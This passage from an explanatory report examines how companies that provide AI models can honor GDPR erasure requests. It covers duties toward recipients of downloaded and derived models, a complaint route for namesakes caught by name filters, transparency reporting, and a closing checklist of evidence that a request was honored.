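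Grasshoff and colleagues apply these rules to three ways of providing a model.

| How the company provides the model | What the law requires | How practical it is |
|---|---|---|
| As a service on its own computers | Changing its own copy | The company controls the only copy |
| As a file for particular customers | Informing them under Article 19, with an updated model where necessary | Feasible, though the files run to many gigabytes |
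| As a public download | Reasonable steps under Article 17(2) | It can hardly reach everyone, since people have downloaded Meta's Llama models over a billion times |

For the second case, CNIL suggests that contracts require customers to use only a regularly updated version. It also encourages developers to announce updates publicly and to ask recipients of older versions to delete or replace them. That lets requesters see how far the company has complied.

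Grasshoff and colleagues note that Article 17(2) has no counterpart for corrections. If a public model gives the wrong birthday for Max Schrems, its developer therefore has a clearer duty to follow up on downloaded copies when he asks for erasure than when he asks for the right date.

The better reading is that a company that only filters its model's output still owes recipients notice, because a customer who receives the model without the filter can still produce the output the filter was meant to block. CNIL's expectation that providers give their customers the same measures supports this reading. The company could argue that it has erased nothing and so owes no notice, but accepting that argument would reward it for choosing the weaker remedy.

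Notices of an erasure request can harm both the requester and his namesakes. If a notice reads "Jens Jensen, bookkeeper in Aarhus, 2009 bankruptcy", every recipient learns the fact he wants forgotten. If it gives only his name, recipients may block the name entirely, which affects everyone who shares it. The company can provide the filter as a service to customers under contract, so that they never see the profile behind it. No list is safe to publish for a model that anyone can download, so the best the company can do there is release a corrected version that covers many requests at once.

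### Models in the dark

Even a diligent company may not know what others have built from its model. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for models that others derive from an earlier one without enough transparency or traceability. They adapted the term from "army in the dark", a Persian expression for contributors whom nobody sees or credits.

Suppose the company licenses its model to a maker of accounting software, which trains it further and supplies it to a bank. A loan officer asks the bank's assistant about the bookkeeper and reads about his bankruptcy. The company has granted his request, but it knows only the software maker, not the bank. Businesses in these chains usually know nothing about participants more than one step away, according to Grasshoff and colleagues. The bookkeeper doesn't even know that the bank's assistant is related to the chatbot he complained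 about. If he writes to the bank, it may fix only its own copy.

Distributing new weights doesn't fully solve this. A derived model may combine several others, and the more it differs from the original, the less likely an update is to remove anything. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like that of ordinary software, but they acknowledge that bandwidth and weak enforcement are obstacles. They also suggest standard procedures for deciding where in the chain to make the change, since the company that receives the request may lack the resources to make it.

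For now, the company can keep a register of direct customers, require them by contract to pass notices on, and tell the requester which kinds of copy it cannot reach. CNIL says the answer to an access request should include the model's recipients where applicable, so the bookkeeper could write to the software maker himself.

### A complaint route for namesakes

No one tells the teacher when the company grants the bookkeeper's request. He may never ask a chatbot about himself, and a parent who asks and gets no answer is unlikely to tell him. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a remedy is harmless.

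If he does notice, the existing forms don't suit him. OpenAI's privacy form is for people who want information removed. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page describes a form for reporting illegal content, but his absence from an answer is not illegal content. (The DSA is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.) According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, users can challenge certain moderation decisions through an internal complaint system. He could try that if he is a user and can show that OpenAI made such a decision.

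A proper route for reporting mistakes would start with the refusal itself. Google faced a similar problem when it began delisting pages, because a notice shown only on searches for requesters' names would have revealed who they were. Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A “Right To Be Forgotten” Request In Google* explains that Google therefore put a notice on name searches in general, so people can no longer tell from the notice whether Google has actually removed something. A chatbot could add a similar line to any answer about a private person, with a link to a form: "We limit some information about people. Tell us if this answer is wrong or leaves you out."

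The form should work without an account and ask for the question, the model's answer, and one or two details that distinguish the namesake from the person who requested erasure. Staff can then ask the model ten questions about the namesake with the remedy switched on and ten with it off. If the remedy is at fault, they narrow it and, with the namesake's permission, add his questions to the namesake set for later tests. There are few other ways to get test data about private people with their consent.

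When a namesake complains, the company's reply should not reveal that someone else with the same name requested erasure. 7% of Danes share their name with exactly one other person, so for them such a reply would identify the requester. The risk is lower for a common name, since "Another Jens Jensen asked us to remove information" could refer to any of 2,815 men in Denmark. The company should tell every complainant what it tested, whether it found a problem in the answers about that person, and when it fixed the problem. It should use the same wording whether the cause was a request, a software fault or thin training data.

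Some complainants will lie. A violent former husband could pose as a relative with the same surname to find out whether the woman he is looking for has requested erasure. He would learn little if staff sent every complainant a standard reply after the same delay, whatever they found. A complaint should never remove the protection for the requester's own facts, however inconvenient the remedy is for the complainant.

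Name blocks should have expiry dates to protect namesakes who never complain, and staff should rerun the namesake set before renewing a block. Staff should review a narrower filter rather than let it expire, because otherwise the model could reveal the bankruptcy again without anyone having decided to allow it. At the review, they can test the model with the filter off. If the newspaper has taken down the article and a newer model produces no leaks in 300 trials, the company may be able to delete both the filter and the bookkeeper's profile.

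### Publisher notices

Publishers once gave search engines an outside check on mistaken removals. They knew things about the pages that Google's reviewers didn't, and UKTN (2014) quotes Google telling European regulators that its notices to publishers had already led it to reconsider some delistings and restore the results.

The Swedish Data Protection Authority found that Google had no legal basis for notifying site owners about delistings, and objected that people might not ask for delisting if they knew the owner would hear about it. A Stockholm court then ruled that the notices breached the requester's privacy. Google seems to have removed details from the notices after that ruling rather than ended them entirely. IAPP's *Google ends publisher notifications of 'right to be forgotten' content removal* (2024) reports that Google stopped telling publishers, but Search Engine Roundtable's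 *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* describes notices that still arrive without listing the affected pages. Google's FAQ also says that it notifies site owners where possible and lets them ask for another review, though a publisher who doesn't know which page is affected can't say much in that review. The EDPB tells search engines that as a general rule they needn't contact the site at all.

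The Swedish objection applies equally to a chatbot company that wants to tell the newspaper about the bookkeeper's request. It applies much less to the teacher's complaint, because the company can discuss the answers about him without revealing who made a request.

### What companies publish

Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses between May 2014 and February 2025. Google delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had decided on. Since 2016, about 91% of requests have come from private individuals. The page also summarizes anonymized cases. For example, Google delisted all 12 pages in the case of an Austrian whose legal proceedings over nationalist lyrics had been dropped, and it refused a request from a Bulgarian politician.

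The roughly 3 million requests cited earlier, which Edwards and Binns attribute to Google's first five years, were evidently web addresses, since Google had received only about 809,000 requests by late May 2019. Demand has kept growing in at least Poland, where requests rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio.

AI companies publish large numbers too, but mostly about other things.

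| Company and period | What it counts | Outcome | Mistakes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014–2025 | Requests to delist pages for a name | 51.3% of addresses delisted | No figure |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 751,976 deletion and 76,626 correction requests | About 98% of deletions and 99% of corrections completed at least in part | No figure |
| SpaceXSI, 2025 | 65 deletion requests to its privacy team from Californians | All completed | No figure |
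| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million banned accounts | 398,000 appeals | 42,000 bans overturned |

The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers users worldwide and doesn't separate out requests about what ChatGPT says. Nearly all the requests succeeded, which suggests that most were routine requests about people's own accounts. The 75,560 completed corrections are unlikely to be corrections of the model, because OpenAI says it may deny a request if, for example, it can't verify the account, and it told Schrems that it couldn't correct his birthday. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, received no correction requests through its privacy team. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government demands for user data and child safety reports, but not erasure requests.

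No company in the table publishes how often a privacy remedy affected the wrong person. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) publishes a similar kind of figure for bans, though these are unrelated to erasure. Its data on overturned bans lets outsiders see that about 11% of appeals succeed.

European rules may produce more information. European Commission guidance describes a standard template for reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and Samsung's *DSA Annual Transparency Report February 2026* (2026) shows that the template's categories include the right to be forgotten. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which subjects it to tougher obligations and possible fines. The law firm Slaughter and May says that OpenAI must comply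 by January 2027. The obligations include assessing risks to fundamental rights, and that assessment seems the right place to consider a remedy that removes namesakes from answers. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

A useful report would give the number of requests about model output, the share granted, the remedy used, the median leak rate and change in namesake refusals, and how many complaints from namesakes led to a fix. None of these would identify a requester.

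### Checklist: was the request honored?

| Check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The company identified the right person | Details that separate him from his namesakes, beyond a name and an ID |
| It told him what it did | A reply stating whether it acted on training data, the model, search or output, and what it could not reach |
| The remedy covers only what he was entitled to | A written description of the suppressed fact, with his other facts still available |
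| The fact no longer appears under his name | No leak in 300 varied questions, or more if a leak would be dangerous |
| It no longer appears without his name | A separate leak rate for descriptions, other languages and longer conversations |
| Namesakes still get answers | Refusal rates before and after, from about 600 questions each |
| No single namesake has vanished | Separate results for those most like the requester |
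| Nobody has inherited his facts | A count of answers that attach the suppressed fact to someone else |
| The system still works for everyone else | Results for unrelated people, before and after |
| The remedy works in every product | Test dates for each app, developer interface and model version, with search on and off |
| Recipients know | Notices under Article 19, and the steps taken under Article 17(2) for public copies |
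| Namesakes can complain | A form that needs no account, and replies that don't expose the requester |
| The remedy will not outlive its purpose | An expiry or review date and the name of the person responsible |
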